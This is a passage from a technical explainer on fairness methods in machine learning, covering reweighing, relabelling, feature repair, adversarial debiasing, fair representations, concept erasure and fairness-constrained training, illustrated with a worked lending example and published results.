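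Other critics question calibration itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that a score can be calibrated for one pair of groups without being calibrated for all the other groups to which the same people belong. Only perfect prediction would make it calibrated for every group. For example, a COMPAS score of seven meant about the same risk for black and white defendants but not for men and women. Anyone who defends calibration as a requirement therefore has to say which groups matter and why, a moral question that can't be settled from the scores.

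The encyclopedia also describes Eva's proposal to replace calibration with "base rate tracking", which requires the groups' average scores to reflect their base rates. Fairness may not always require this, according to the encyclopedia, since airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others. Base rate tracking would also conflict with equal error rates, because it is essentially the weaker condition that McNamara proved incompatible with equalized odds.

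Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines people with unlabelled coins, which all have a bias of 0.1 in room A and 0.3 in room B. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in A and 0.3 for everyone in B, so the algorithm has to use the room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and let the algorithm use group membership. A similar choice arises over whether COMPAS should use sex.

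Even if Hedden is right, the conclusion applies only to predictions. Hedden allows that decisions based on fair predictions can be unjust, and suggests that the remedy may be to change social conditions or to set different risk thresholds for different groups. A lender could accept Hedden's argument, keep its calibrated scores unchanged, and still equalize its true positive rates.

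## Reweighting, relabelling and repairing the training data

A lender can try to meet its chosen criterion by changing the training data, which is called pre-processing. The best-known pre-processing methods come from *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) and aim at demographic parity. Kamiran and Calders reason that a model's decisions will probably be unrelated to group if outcome and group are unrelated in its training data.

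### Reweighing

Reweighing gives each training record a weight, which determines how much the record counts during training. A record from group a with outcome y gets:

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually have it. In the lending example, suppose the lender has complete records for all 2,000 applicants. Each group makes up half of the applicants, and half of all applicants would repay, so the numerator is 0.25 for every combination.

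| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 590 | 0.847 | 500 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 410 | 1.220 | 500 |
| Group 2, repaid | 410 | 1.220 | 500 |
| Group 2, defaulted | 590 | 0.847 | 500 |

The weighted base rate is now 50% in both groups. The lender trains a new model on the weighted records, using each applicant's original score and group as inputs. In group 2, the weights multiply the odds of repayment by about 1.44, so the 300 applicants who scored 0.5 now score 0.590. In group 1, the weights divide the odds by the same factor, so applicants who scored 0.5 now score 0.410.

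At a threshold of 0.5, the lender now accepts 500 people from each group, whereas with the old scores it would have accepted 500 and 200. At its usual threshold of 0.6, group 2's middle applicants fall just short, so no decision changes. If the new model uses only the original score and not the group, the three scores become 0.226, 0.5 and 0.774 for everyone, and no decision changes at either threshold.

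The size of the groups matters as well. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give a formula for logistic regression, a standard model that adds up contributions to the log-odds of the outcome. If the model includes the group and fits the data well, reweighing changes the log-odds of everyone in group a by:

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | A = a), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

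This moves each group towards the overall base rate. The larger group mostly determines that rate, so the smaller group's scores move further. If group 1 had 9,000 applicants with the same mix of scores, the overall base rate would be 57.2%, and group 2's middle applicants would score 0.658 instead of 0.590. They would then get loans at a threshold of 0.6, only because more people from group 1 had applied.

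Either way, the new scores are no longer calibrated within groups. Half of group 2's middle applicants would repay, whatever the model now estimates.

### Relabelling and resampling

Massaging, Kamiran and Calders' name for relabelling, changes some of the recorded outcomes:

1. Train a model on the original records and rank people by their estimated chance of the good outcome.
2. Calculate M = (gap in base rates) × n₁ × n₂ / n, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and n is their total.
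3. In the group with the lower base rate, relabel the M highest-ranked bad outcomes as good.
4. In the other group, relabel the M lowest-ranked good outcomes as bad.
5. Train the final model on the altered records.

For the lender, M is 90. In group 2, 40 defaulters with scores of 0.8 and 50 with scores of 0.5 are relabelled as repayers. In group 1, 40 repayers with scores of 0.2 and 50 with scores of 0.5 are relabelled as defaulters. Both groups then have a base rate of 50%. Choosing the records whose labels agree least with the model's scores keeps the loss of accuracy small.

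Preferential sampling keeps the labels but duplicates or drops records near the decision boundary until each combination of group and outcome has the size that independence implies, which is 500 here. The lender drops the 180 records that massaging would relabel and duplicates 90 of the group 2 repayers who scored 0.2 and 90 of the group 1 defaulters who scored 0.8. A simpler version, uniform sampling, picks the records to duplicate or drop at random, and so approximates reweighing for software that cannot use weights.

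A model that sees the group would then give these scores:

| Original score | Reweighing, group 1 | Reweighing, group 2 | Massaging, group 1 | Massaging, group 2 | Preferential sampling, group 1 | Preferential sampling, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.265 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 | 0.735 | 0.852 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.678 | 1 |

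All three methods produce the same base rates in the data and equalize selection rates at a threshold of 0.5, but only massaging raises the scores of group 2's middle applicants above 0.6. The scores of 0 and 1 are an artefact of having only three score levels, but they show how far altered data can depart from the facts. In the massaged data, everyone at the top of group 2 repays, when in fact one in five defaults.

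Kamiran and Calders wanted final models that do not use the protected attribute to make predictions. In the lending example, none of the three methods changes the decisions of such a model. The methods worked much better in the researchers' own tests. In census records of 48,842 Americans, the share of men with high incomes was 19.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. In the predictions of a decision tree trained on these records, the gap was 16.5 points, and it was 16.7 points when the sex column was deleted. Preferential sampling cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. The results were similar whether or not the model could use sex to make predictions.

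Proxies probably explain the difference. The census records include people's occupations and whether they are a husband or a wife, so a model can adjust its predictions by sex without using the sex column. The lender's new model has only the score, so it cannot treat two people with the same score differently. When the protected attribute is hidden, these methods therefore depend on the proxies that people usually worry about.

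The methods reduced the gap most with models that change a lot when their training data changes slightly, such as decision trees. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the most similar past cases, and the more cases it averaged over, the less the methods reduced its gap and its accuracy.

### Repairing the features

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes a repair that changes the features but not the outcomes. For each numerical feature, it finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and gives the person the median of those values, which for two groups is the midpoint. In the paper's invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above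 their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625.

If the lender repairs its scores in this way, breaking ties at random, each group has 200 people at 0.2, 300 at 0.35, 300 at 0.65 and 200 at 0.8. Any threshold on the repaired score selects equal shares of both groups. With a threshold of 0.6, the lender accepts everyone in group 1 who originally scored 0.8 and everyone in group 2 who originally scored 0.5 or 0.8. These are the same loans as in the most profitable solution under demographic parity.

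A new model trained on the repaired scores without group membership would reproduce them, since 65% of people with a repaired score of 0.65 would repay. But if the model is also given group membership, it learns that 80% of group 1 repay at that score and only 50% of group 2. It then recovers the original scores, and the 30-point gap in selection rates returns. Feature repair therefore fails when the model can tell the groups apart, an ability that reweighing requires.

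The decision depends on an applicant's group even when the group is withheld from the model, because the lender must know it to repair a new applicant's score. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) notes that the implementation it tested changes the test data as well as the training data.

The guarantee is also weaker with several features, because the method repairs each one separately. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high savings. In group 1 the same people have both, while in group 2 income and savings are independent. Neither feature needs repair, yet a lender that requires both will accept 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2.

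Feldman and colleagues offer a test for this kind of leftover information. Any classifier that fails the four-fifths rule can also be used to predict people's group, by predicting the favoured group for everyone it selects and the disadvantaged group for everyone else. If β is the disadvantaged group's selection rate, the average of this prediction's error rates for the two groups, called the balanced error rate, is at most 1/2 − β/8. The lender's original decisions give a balanced error rate of 35%, well below the limit of 47.5%. If no model can predict the group with an error rate within the limit, no classifier that uses the same features and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group can fail the rule. The test is very hard to pass when β is small, because the limit is then close to 50%, the error rate of pure guessing.

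A lender can also repair the data partially, by moving each value a fraction λ of the way to the common one. In tests by Feldman and colleagues, full repair reduced accuracy much more on one dataset than on another. Accuracy, measured as one minus the balanced error rate, fell from about 74% to 72% on census incomes. On German credit records, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

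### Optimised transformation

The methods so far fix in advance how the data will change. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, instead search for the least disruptive change that meets stated limits. They replace each person's features X and outcome Y with new values X′ and Y′, drawn at random with probabilities that depend on X, Y and the group. The search chooses these probabilities to:

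- minimize the difference between the distribution of (X′, Y′) and that of (X, Y)
- subject to |P(Y′ = y | A = a) / P_T(y) − 1| ≤ ε for every outcome y and group a, where P_T is a target distribution
- subject to an expected distortion of at most c for every combination of features, outcome and group

The user defines the distortion by assigning a penalty to each possible change. Without a limit on distortion, the method could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. This would make outcome and group independent and leave the overall distribution unchanged, but each person's record would no longer describe them.

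In a test on about 5,000 of ProPublica's COMPAS records, Calmon and colleagues defined four groups by race and sex and limited how much the recorded reoffending rate could differ between any two of them. They set a penalty of 10,000 on changing a record to show a new offence for someone who had none. The recorded rate fell from 59.3% to 40.4% for black men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men. The rates for women, 39.3% and 36.7%, did not change. Limits can be too tight for any solution to exist, as happened when the distortion limit was halved and ε was reduced to about 0.2.

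The limits on the data also apply to an accurate model's predictions if the model uses the group. If the model does not use the group, they apply only when the group affects Y′ solely through X′. Requiring this makes the optimization much harder to solve. The method must also transform new applicants' features, and because it does so randomly, two people with identical records can receive different transformed features.

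### Why balanced data do not guarantee balanced decisions

Making outcome and group independent in the data restricts neither the lender's threshold nor the inputs its model uses. It also guarantees little about how the model will treat new applicants, because they have no weights. After reweighing, the weighted average score is 0.5 in both groups, but the unweighted averages among real applicants are 0.520 in group 1 and 0.480 in group 2. Even if the lender accepted each person with a probability equal to their score, the groups' acceptance rates would differ by 4 percentage points.

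The gap remains because reweighing changes the mix of features too. By giving more weight to group 2's repayers, it makes that group look financially stronger than it is. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, set out two conditions that together are enough for balancing to remove a model's reliance on the group:

- Among people with the same outcome, the features that bear on the outcome must have the same distribution in every group.
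- Within each group, the remaining features must carry no information about the outcome or about the features that bear on it.

The lender's data don't meet the first condition, because people who would repay tend to score higher in group 1 than in group 2. Schrouff and colleagues expect the same problem in most tasks where the features cause the outcome, for example when income affects repayment. The conditions are more likely to hold when the outcome causes the features, such as when a handwritten digit determines the pixels in its image.

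They tested this with images of digits that had a coloured strip across the top. In the training images, the colour usually matched the correct label. Balancing reduced the violation of equalized odds between the colours from 0.54 to 0.02. When the colour instead depended on both the digit and the hidden group, which breaks the second condition, the violation was 0.55 even with balanced data.

*FairBalance* (2021) aims for equalized odds with weights similar to those of reweighing. It weights each example by the size of its group divided by the number of group members with the same outcome, so that good and bad outcomes carry equal total weight within each group. In the lending example, these weights are twice those of reweighing because half of all applicants repay, and they produce the same model. At a threshold of 0.5, that model satisfies demographic parity but not equalized odds. The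 two methods differ only when the overall base rate is not 50%.

Reweighing, massaging, both kinds of sampling and feature repair are best understood as attempts to achieve demographic parity. Partial repair can target the four-fifths rule, and Calmon and colleagues' method can target any ratio the user sets. None of these methods is designed for calibration or predictive parity. The lender has to measure its actual decisions to find out which criteria they satisfy.

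### When the labels are biased

Relabelling a manager's rating may correct an error, but relabelling a default as a repayment introduces one. Kamiran and Calders had biased decisions in mind, including those of an employment agency that had favoured white men for senior jobs. They assume that discrimination most likely affected borderline cases, which is a further reason to change those records first.

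Even then, massaging may restore the wrong number of labels. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 workers in each group are good, but managers rate only 300 in group 2 as good. M is 100, so massaging changes 100 ratings in group 2 from poor to good and 100 in group 1 from good to poor, leaving each group with 400 good ratings. At least half of the 200 wrongly rated workers in group 2 keep their poor ratings, and 100 correct ratings in group 1 become false. This happens because massaging keeps the total number of good outcomes fixed, which suits a bank with a set number of loans but not an employer whose records understate the number of good workers.

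Massaging also relies on a ranking learned from the suspect ratings. If managers' errors are random, good workers with poor ratings still resemble other good workers and rank highly. But if managers mark down people with career breaks, those people will also rank low, and massaging will not correct the ratings of the good workers among them.

Accuracy measured against biased labels is a poor guide to whether a repair worked, since a model that corrects the bias will appear to make more mistakes. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of depression after childbirth. If doctors screen women from minority groups less often, records understate these women's risk, and reweighing may correct for that. But if the records are accurate and the risk is higher in a minority group, reweighing lowers its members' predicted risk and more of them go without care.

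### Several groups and small cells

The reweighing formula works for any number of groups, but it becomes unstable when few people share a combination of group and outcome. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 applicants belong to a third group and only one of them repaid. If half of all applicants repaid, that person's record has a weight of 10, so the model's predictions for the group depend largely on one borrower. If none of the 20 had repaid, the group would have no record of repayment to weight.

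Combining attributes quickly produces such small cells, but handling each attribute separately can hide a problem. Kamiran and Calders note that black women may be at a disadvantage while white women are favoured, so balancing by sex alone could help women who are already favoured. Feldman and colleagues repaired census data for race and sex together, and lost only slightly more accuracy than in whichever of the two separate repairs reduced it more. They attribute this partly to the size of the dataset. Calmon and colleagues suggest merging categories when data are limited, and warn that with very few records for a group it is hard even to establish that discrimination exists.

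### Recent tests

In a recent test to isolate the effect of group size, Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of several conditions, with correct labels and an illness affecting between 7% and 13.5% of each group. Reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between groups. It also narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but partly by missing more cases in the group with more illness.

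The harm was greatest when the group with more illness was a minority of 20%. Its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, and this increase accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing of the gap. When that group was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for all six model types tested, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gaps would have seen an improvement and no harm.

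In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025), which added known biases to data, reweighing usually reduced the gaps, but only slightly, and ordinary models trained on a fixed dataset became less accurate in every scenario. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) reports much better results for reweighing and almost no change from feature repair, but it measured both on the processed datasets. Reweighing balances the outcomes in a dataset by construction and feature repair leaves them unchanged, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either method affects a classifier's decisions.

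Developers increasingly train on synthetic records, which software generates to resemble real ones. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested synthetic data made with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person. Among the pre-processing methods it compared, reweighing gave the most stable and predictable improvements in fairness, with some loss of accuracy. Weaker privacy made the data more useful for prediction but barely changed how the methods compared.

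d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, alter the protected attribute itself. Their method switches the recorded group for a randomly chosen share of the training records, from 10% to 100%, while also searching for good settings for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It then offers the user a range of models with different balances between accuracy and the gap in selection rates. In their tests it made ordinary models significantly fairer with little loss of predictive performance, including for groups defined by several attributes. Switching the recorded group leaves the proxies in place, however, and it would do nothing for the lender, whose scores already contain everything that the group reveals about repayment.

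## Adversarial debiasing and learned representations

After reweighing, relabelling or feature repair, a model can often still infer a person's group from a combination of features. Another approach replaces all of a person's features with a list of numbers, called a representation or code. The code should keep what is useful for prediction and hide the group, so that a model given only the code has little information it could use to discriminate by group.

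### Prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, imagine two parties. An impartial body produces the codes, and companies train whatever classifiers they like on them. Each code describes how closely a person resembles a set of prototypes, which are invented people whose features the method learns. If d(x, v_k) is the distance between a person's features x and prototype k, the person's weight on that prototype is:

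m_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

A person's weights add up to 1. Training chooses the prototypes, and a prediction for each one, to minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

- the difference between the groups' average weights on each prototype, added up over all prototypes
- the squared error in reconstructing people's features from their weights
- the error in predicting Y

A person's score is the average of the prototypes' predictions, using that person's weights. If both groups have the same average weight on every prototype, they also have the same average score.

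In a test on American census records, the average weights of men and women differed by at most 0.0027 on any prototype. Zemel and colleagues then used the codes they had learned for predicting income to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than for a model that used the original features, and the gap between the sexes was more than 97% smaller.

However, equal average weights do not remove all information about group membership. Suppose there are two prototypes. Everyone in group 1 has a weight of 0.5 on each, while half of group 2 has all its weight on the first prototype and the other half has all its weight on the second. The averages match, but a lender that accepted only people with a weight above 0.9 on the first prototype would select half of group 2 and nobody in group 1.

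### The adversarial game

Adversarial methods check during training whether the code still contains information about the group. Edwards and Storkey, in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), added a second neural network, the adversary, which learns to predict the group from the code. They trained the encoder, the network that produces the code, to make the adversary fail.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, applied adversarial debiasing to a model's output. Their method works with any predictor that learns by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each of the model's weights increases, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the loss.

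At every training step, the adversary changes its own weights to reduce L_A, its loss in predicting A. The predictor changes its weights in the direction opposite to:

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

Both gradients here are with respect to the predictor's weights. The terms are:

- **∇L_P** is the gradient of the predictor's own loss. With this term alone, the rule would be ordinary training.
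- **proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A)** is the part of ∇L_P that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it stops the predictor from helping the adversary as a side effect of improving its own predictions.
- **α∇L_A** has a minus sign, so it makes the predictor increase the adversary's loss. The number α sets how strongly.

For example, suppose the predictor has two weights, ∇L_P is (3, 4), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 1. Without the projection, the rule gives (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4). The predictor steps in the opposite direction, (−2, −4), which reduces the adversary's loss. With the projection, the rule gives (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4). The predictor's step is (1, −4), which increases the adversary's loss and reduces the predictor's.

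Zhang and colleagues prove that if even the best possible adversary gains nothing from seeing the output, the output is independent of A. Their proof that training will reach this point assumes that the adversary's loss has a simple curved shape, which they acknowledge is usually not true for neural networks.

### Choosing a criterion through the adversary's inputs

The criterion depends on what the adversary sees:

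| Adversary's input | People it learns from | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Output | everyone | demographic parity |
| Output and true Y | everyone | equalized odds |
| Output | people with Y = 1 | equal opportunity |

In the lending example, an adversary given only the lender's decisions can predict group 1 for everyone accepted and group 2 for everyone refused, as in Feldman and colleagues' test. At a threshold of 0.6, its accuracy would be 65%. Under demographic parity, that accuracy would fall to 50%.

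An adversary that also receives Y, whether each person would repay, can predict group better than chance even without the decisions. Of the 1,000 people who would repay, 590 are in group 1, and of the 1,000 who would default, 590 are in group 2, so predictions from Y alone are correct 59% of the time. Adding the decisions raises this to 65%. Equalized odds requires only that the decisions add no information about group beyond what Y provides, so the lender can satisfy it even though the adversary still does better than chance.

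In practice, the adversary receives the classifier's score instead of its decision, because gradient descent needs an output that changes smoothly. Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary an adjustable parameter that can push scores towards 0 or 1, so that the adversary can also detect differences in the final decisions.

### The income experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the same census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used logistic regression and aimed for equalized odds between the sexes. Their counts for the 16,281 people in the test set give these rates:

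| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| FPR | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| PPV | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining gaps in TPR and FPR were not statistically significant. But the new model correctly identified only two more high-earning women, while it missed 222 more high-earning men and wrongly predicted high incomes for 193 more women.

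The PPVs had been nearly equal but ended up 26 points apart. Chouldechova's identity makes a gap like this unavoidable, because 30% of the men had high incomes and only 11% of the women did. If these predictions had been loan approvals, nearly all the additional loans to women would have gone to people who defaulted.

### One code for several tasks

Training against an adversary that sees only the classifier's output protects only that prediction. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) wanted a data owner to be able to sell codes to companies that might not care about fairness, or might even want to discriminate, so in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* they let the adversary see the whole code. Their method, LAFTR, can also train the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the original features, because otherwise the code might keep only what the first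 task needs.

They score the adversary as follows:

adversary's score = share of group 1 it identifies + share of group 2 it identifies − 1

An adversary that guesses at random scores 0, and one that identifies every group correctly scores 1. The formula treats the groups separately, so the adversary cannot do well by always naming the larger group.

This score limits how unequal later decisions can be. Any classifier that uses the code can also serve as an adversary. The lender's classifier would score 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3, which is its gap in selection rates. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as any such classifier, so no classifier that uses the code can have a gap larger than the best adversary's score. The limit holds for any task, including ones the data owner never considered. For equalized odds, the adversary also sees Y, and a similar score limits the sum of the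 gaps in TPR and FPR.

Madras and colleagues tested reuse of the codes on the insurance records of more than 60,000 patients. They trained the encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70, using an index of mortality risk as Y. They then used the codes to predict claims for ten medical conditions, with no further fairness measures. The sum of the two error gaps averaged 0.16 over the ten tasks, compared with 0.26 for models trained directly on the original data. LAFTR was the fairest of five methods on seven of the tasks, and its predictions were only slightly less accurate than the others'. When the adversary was given only the original prediction and Y, the average was 0.25, so hiding age in one prediction did little to reduce the error gaps in the others.

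The improvement in error gaps was not guaranteed, because the limit for equalized odds applies only to the outcome used to train the adversary. The limit for demographic parity also applies to new tasks, but when base rates differ, no classifier can predict perfectly from a representation that contains no information about the group.

### What a weak adversary misses

These limits depend on the best possible adversary, and the one used in training may be much weaker. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) points out that the training adversary's success gives only a lower bound on how unfair a later classifier could be.

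In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, while hiding whether its author wrote in African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a stand-in for race. The groups were the same size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which suggested that the network's learned representation no longer revealed race.

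Elazar and Goldberg then stopped changing the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to predict race from its codes. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it reached 56.0% accuracy. On tweets that the encoder had never seen, an attacker reached 59.7%. When the encoder was trained for another task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, an attacker reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training, attackers had reached 64.5% on the emoji task and 71.5% on the mentions task, so the method removed some of the information about race but far from all of it.

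By Madras and colleagues' formula, an attacker with 56.0% accuracy scores 0.12, which means a classifier built on those codes could have a gap in selection rates of 12 percentage points. For the attacker with 63.1% accuracy, the gap could be 26 points.

An attacker probably does better because it trains on fixed codes, while the adversary has to learn from codes that keep changing. The encoder can also learn to hide information in a form that the adversary handles badly. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) describes an experiment in which a network with the same design as the adversary could not predict the protected attribute at all from the original codes, but could after a simple rescaling.

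A stronger adversary helps only up to a point. Elazar and Goldberg reduced the attacker's accuracy on the emoji task from 56.0% to 54.8% by using five adversaries at once, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. When they gave a single adversary five times the usual weight, the network predicted emojis no better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues also found training "touchy" because the wrong settings made it diverge quickly. Their first models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they got better results by increasing α gradually. When *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) repeated adversarial debiasing on the census records, the gap in selection rates was 16.3 ± 7.5 points. Training with a loss that directly penalized this gap left a gap of only 1.3 ± 1.0 points, with slightly higher accuracy. Researchers proposing a competing method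 have little reason to tune the adversary carefully, but the wide variation is consistent with the instability Zhang and colleagues reported.

Some newer methods offer guarantees that do not depend on a particular adversary. On three datasets, the method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) kept the gap in selection rates below a chosen limit at least 90% of the time. Most of the methods it was compared with could not do this consistently.

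How much leakage matters depends on who will use the codes. A classifier may ignore the group information that remains in them, and a lender that trains its own classifier can measure whether its decisions are fair. A data owner that sells codes to others cannot measure the buyers' decisions, so it needs the stronger guarantee that the codes contain little information about the group.

### Images and language models

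Adversarial methods are most useful for images, speech and text, where nobody can list the proxies for the protected attribute, but recent results are mixed. For a table with a dozen columns, explicit constraints on training are often simpler.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison on images, reported in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They tuned each method separately on seven datasets and compared it with well-tuned ordinary training. LAFTR improved performance for both groups on three datasets. On three others, it helped the group that was already better served and harmed the other. Random changes to the training images, such as rotations, were not designed for fairness but improved performance for both groups on all seven datasets.

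On images of skin lesions, with age as the protected attribute, LAFTR came much closer to equal selection rates and equalized odds than ordinary training did. But the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.85 to 0.82 for the age group on which the model already performed worse. A doctor would have to decide whether more equal rates justify worse cancer detection in that group.

Individual papers often report better results. In *AdFair-CLIP*, Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training made chest X-ray diagnosis both fairer and more accurate. Tan and colleagues suggest that such differences may arise because many papers compare their methods with poorly tuned ordinary models.

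*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used an adversary to hide patients' recorded race in a language model that summarizes hospital notes. The model is not a classifier, but other software might use its internal codes for classification. The five racial categories were equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Using the code that the adversary saw, a new attacker identified race correctly only 20.3% of the time, compared with 23.0% after ordinary training. The figure rose to 22.7% when training continued from 1,200 to 2,000 steps.

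The adversary also protected only the representation it was trained against. Attackers could still identify race about 32% of the time from another representation, an average over all the words in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues trained the adversary against that average, the figure was still about 31%.

Concept erasure avoids adversarial training by editing the representations of an already trained model. One such method, LEACE, calculates the edit from a formula. According to *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), it guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute on the data used to fit LEACE. A nonlinear classifier may still be able to recover it.

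Erasing the attribute may also do little for the criterion a developer cares about. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) applied LEACE to a model that predicts professions from short biographies. The gap in true positive rates between men and women fell only from 14.2 to 12.1 points. One reason is that completely hiding gender leads to demographic parity, which does not imply equal true positive rates when men and women work in different professions.

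Nonlinear erasure removes more but also tends to discard useful information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which used the same biographies, reducing an attacker's accuracy on gender from 84% to 70% lowered accuracy on professions from 77.5% to 72.6%. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off. Its method, applied to codes from a DeepSeek language model, reduced accuracy on gender to about 57% while keeping accuracy on professions at 76%. At that level of erasure, an earlier method's accuracy on professions was only 50% to 70%.

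## Training under a fairness constraint

Adversarial training enforces a fairness criterion only as well as the adversary can detect violations of it. A more direct in-processing method adds the criterion to training as a constraint and searches for the most accurate classifier whose gap between groups stays within a limit.

Selection rates and error rates are hard to constrain during training because they count decisions. Training software usually improves a model through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment changes a rate only if it moves somebody across the threshold. The lender selects 20% of group 2 at every threshold from 0.5 up to 0.8, and 50% as soon as the threshold falls below 0.5. Between such jumps the gradient of the rate is zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the model. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) also point out in *Fairness Constraints* that limits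 on selection rates are not convex. Software can reliably find the best solution to a convex problem, but on a non-convex one it may stop at a solution that is only better than those close to it.

### Limiting the covariance

Zafar and colleagues replaced the gap in selection rates with a quantity that changes smoothly, the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary. They require:

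−c ≤ (1/N) × Σ (z_i − z̄) × d(x_i) ≤ c

N is the number of people, z_i is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and z̄ is the average of z. The distance d(x_i) is positive for people the classifier accepts and negative for people it rejects. With two groups, the covariance equals the gap between their average distances multiplied by both groups' shares of the population, so the constraint limits that gap. The constraint is convex for common models such as logistic regression, and the trained classifier doesn't need group membership as an input.

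In tests on census incomes and a bank's marketing records, lowering c brought the selection rates closer together, often with only a small loss of accuracy. On the census data, the constrained models accepted more women and fewer men, while on the bank data they only rejected more people from the group with the higher selection rate. Zafar and colleagues therefore offer another version that minimizes the covariance without rejecting chosen people whom the ordinary model accepted. This version was less accurate on both datasets at the same ratio of selection rates.

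### When the stand-in passes and the rates do not

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between covariance and selection rates but did not derive it. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) show how the link can fail in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*.

One problem is that moving the whole boundary changes the selection rates but not the covariance. If an applicant's distance from the boundary is their score minus the threshold, the two groups' average distances differ by 0.18 at every threshold, so the covariance is always 0.045. But the gap in selection rates is 30 percentage points at a threshold of 0.6 and zero at 0.1, where the lender accepts everyone.

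The covariance can also be zero while the gap remains. At a threshold of 0.6, the average distance is −0.01 in group 1 and −0.19 in group 2. Suppose a flexible model could recognise group 2 from proxies, and moved the 200 people it already accepts in that group from 0.2 above the boundary to 1.1 above it. Both averages would be −0.01 and the constraint would hold exactly, but no decision would change. Lohaus and colleagues found signs of this when they trained models on census data. Tightening the covariance limit had almost no effect on the gap in selection rates for complex models, but worked better for simpler ones.

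Stricter stand-ins can fail in the opposite way, by ruling out every classifier. One earlier method bounds the true gap from above and below, which guarantees fairness if a solution exists. On a small synthetic dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy the bounds when the permitted gap was 113 percentage points or less, even though the largest possible gap is 100.

SearchFair trains with a smooth stand-in for the fairness gap but checks the real gap. It adds λ times the stand-in to the loss, and as λ rises, the trained model moves from favouring one group to favouring the other. A binary search then finds the value of λ at which the real gap is zero. This works if the gap changes continuously with λ, which requires that almost nobody lies exactly on the decision boundary. A population with only three scores, like the lender's, would not meet this requirement.

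SearchFair kept the gaps close to zero on six datasets, and only one competing method matched it. But on the census income data, every method that achieved demographic parity did so by giving nearly everyone the same prediction. The models did not have sex as an input, so their situation was similar to that of the lender when it ignores group, which can equalize its selection rates only by lending to nobody or by ignoring the scores.

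### Penalties on whole distributions

Recent penalties compare the groups' entire distributions of scores instead of their averages. If the distributions are identical, every threshold selects the same share of each group.

The penalty in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* measures how far two distributions fail to overlap. For scores with a few fixed values, where p and q are the shares of each group at each value, it is:

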